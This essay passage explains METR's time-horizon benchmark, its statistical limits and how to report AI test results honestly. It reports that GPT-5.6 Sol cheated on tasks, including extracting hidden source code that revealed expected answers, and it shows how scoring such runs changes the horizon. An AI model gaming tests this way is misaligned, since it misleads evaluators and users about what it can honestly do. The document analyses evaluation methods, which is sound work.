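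1. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks, METR relies on estimates instead.
2. It sets up the model on a small development set of tasks, then runs it six times on each task in a separate, larger test set.
3. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
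4. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which it crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic, and, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, it relates success to the logarithm of the human time. If *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls, one can write it as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. Two points determine the curve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.58. On that curve, the chance of success is 33% for a 16-hour task and reaches 99% only for tasks of about seven seconds or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

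The 50% horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which a model succeeds about half the time. People often misread it as the time the model spends working, which is usually much shorter, or assume that the model has an even chance on every task of that length. A single horizon hides how much success varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

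In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph of 50% success does not address reliability at all. He is right that the 50% figure alone does not show that a system works reliably, and the 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 show how large the difference can be. But a user who could tell in advance which third of the tasks GPT-5 always completes could rely on it for those tasks.

### Too few long tasks

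To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. By 2026, the best models were completing some of METR's longest tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Only five would take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

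Five tasks are very few for this purpose. Even if a model completes all five, the 95% lower bound on its success rate for such tasks is only 55%. If it fails one, the bound drops to 34%. Running each task six times gives a better measure of success on those five but adds no new tasks.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Estimates below that length had already become very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

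When an estimated horizon is longer than the longest tasks in the suite, it depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve. *How to game the METR plot* criticises both this dependence and the small number of tasks in the range that decides the result. The estimates can still be useful, but testers who report a horizon of 100 hours from such a suite should label it as an extrapolation.

### Three ways to score cheating

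In June 2026, METR ran the same suite on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

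| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval | What the estimate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Tasks completed within the rules |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Success in the remaining runs, with no data for several long tasks |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – | Tasks completed by any means, including exploits |

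At 2,000 working hours a year, 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This suits a customer who wants honest work, but it may understate what the model could do, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it. Leaving out the runs with cheating can make the horizon too long if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, because this removes tasks it would otherwise have failed. METR published all three results and said that none was a robust measurement. It added that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, so testers should report those too.

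### Newer tasks and real work

METR published another update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence about abilities relevant to AI research, which they say are getting harder to measure. The new suite adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

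*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that would take a person about one working week. That would be well beyond the older suite's 16-hour limit, but the figure is second-hand and is given without an interval. Together with the result on designing evaluations, the figure also suggests that a model's time horizon on one kind of task is a poor guide to its horizon on another.

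The difference may be even larger between test tasks and everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal company data to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. He estimates that these are 33 and 41 times shorter, respectively, than the horizons extrapolated from METR's results using a general index of AI capability.

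Part of this gap arises because METR times professionals who are new to each project. Naam mentions estimates that a specialist could be up to ten times faster, which would still leave a factor of three or four. The tasks also differ. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges in its own paper, such as automatic scoring, no interaction with other agents and few penalties for mistakes.

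The benchmark does compare models on the same well-defined tasks, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that it reveals almost nothing of substance. Naam concedes that the charts may be correct about the benchmark. Both criticisms apply to a claim such as "AI can do 12-hour jobs", but not to "this model completes about half of self-contained software tasks that take a newcomer 12 hours", if the interval is also reported.

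### One success, reported twice

Suppose an AI agent writes an adder that does well on sums of up to 320 digits. Read from top to bottom, the left column of this table is a report that overstates this result, and the middle column is a proper report.

| Overclaimed | Properly reported | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "We tested our adder on sums far harder than any it had seen." | "According to the agent's complete log, it developed the adder on pairs of equally long numbers of 1 to 20 digits. Before testing, we fixed eight longer lengths, from 21 to 320 digits." | Gives the development range and the rungs |
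| "It scored 99%." | "It got 25 of 25 random sums right at each length up to 161 digits, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at each of these lengths is 11.3%. At 320 digits, it got 23 of 25 right." | Replaces the average with a result for each rung |
| – | "The other two answers hit our ten-second limit. We doubled the limit and repeated the whole series with new sums, and every answer was right." | Diagnoses the failures and reports both runs |
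| – | "We also tested a 320-digit number with a 5-digit number, in both orders, and sums with a carry through at least 100 columns. It got 20 of 20 right in each of these three groups." | Shows unequal and extreme cases separately |
| – | "The agent wrote the adder in a single attempt, and we discarded no other versions." | Gives the number of attempts |
| "This proves that it has learned the general rule," | "The results are consistent with a general rule. They rule out the column tables and the 128-bit program, but not a fixed limit above 320 digits." | Lowers the grade of the claim and names the rivals |
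| "and it can add numbers of any length." | "The longest numbers we tested had 320 digits." | Replaces "any length" with the largest value tested |

A proper report can be summarized in one sentence that includes the limits of the test: "The adder made no errors on numbers of up to 320 digits when it had enough time, and we don't know how it does on longer numbers." The limits belong in the summary because people often repeat a headline without the caveats below it.

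### One failure, reported twice

Now suppose a language model gets every 100-digit sum in a test wrong. An overclaimed report might read:

> The model cannot add 100-digit numbers. It has only memorised short sums and has no general method of addition.

A proper report of the same invented test follows, with the changes in bold:

> The model **did not** complete **any of 25 random sums** of two 100-digit numbers **within a limit of 1,000 tokens**. **All 25 answers reached the limit. In 22 of them, every column was right up to that point, and in the other three the model had dropped a carry.** **With a limit of 10,000 tokens, it got 21 of 25 new sums right (95% interval: 64% to 95%).** **We don't know which lengths its developers trained it on.** **The results show that it makes mistakes at this length even with enough room, but not that it lacks a general method.**

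The first change replaces a claim about what the model can do with a description of what happened. The token limit and the second run explain most of the failures, but the three dropped carries show that the limit wasn't the only problem. The revision omits the claim about memorising because nothing in the test supported it.

A report can sometimes say that a system "cannot" do a task. The code of the 128-bit program shows that it has no room for a 100-digit sum, which proves that it cannot add 100-digit numbers. If nobody can read how a system works, testers need a long record of failures after they have removed the limits and checked the other explanations before they write "cannot", and even then they should state the conditions.

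### Decisions that can't wait

Caution has drawbacks. A company that refuses to use the adder until someone proves it correct may go without a good program for years. If testers refuse to draw any conclusion, managers will still have to decide, perhaps based on one impressive demonstration.

A claim that covers only a tested range can still support a decision to use the system within that range. The company can put a check in front of the adder that accepts numbers of up to 320 digits and sends longer ones to a slower program it already trusts. The check has to cover combinations as well as single values, so if nobody has tested a long number with a short one, those pairs should also go to the slower program. The company can also run a random sample of the accepted sums through both programs, which tests the adder on the numbers people actually use. To raise the limit, the company needs to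 test the adder on longer numbers.

A wide interval can be enough for a decision if every value in it leads to the same choice. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI coding model, METR reported a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement. If the risks in question require a model that can do weeks of work alone, the judgment is the same whether the true horizon is one hour or six.

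The three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were too far apart for this. METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence is a reasonable basis for a decision that can't wait, but weaker than a direct measurement, because the developer supplied some of it and a trend can't rule out a sudden jump.

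Restricting use to the tested range doesn't help when the ability itself is the danger. Suppose testers want to know whether a model can break into a well-defended network, and it fails 25 times with a budget of one hour per attempt. Readers should treat a report that the model did not succeed under these limits as a warning, because an attacker may have a month and thousands of attempts. The testers should raise the budget until more time no longer improves the results. If they have to choose safeguards before then, they should assume the model could succeed.
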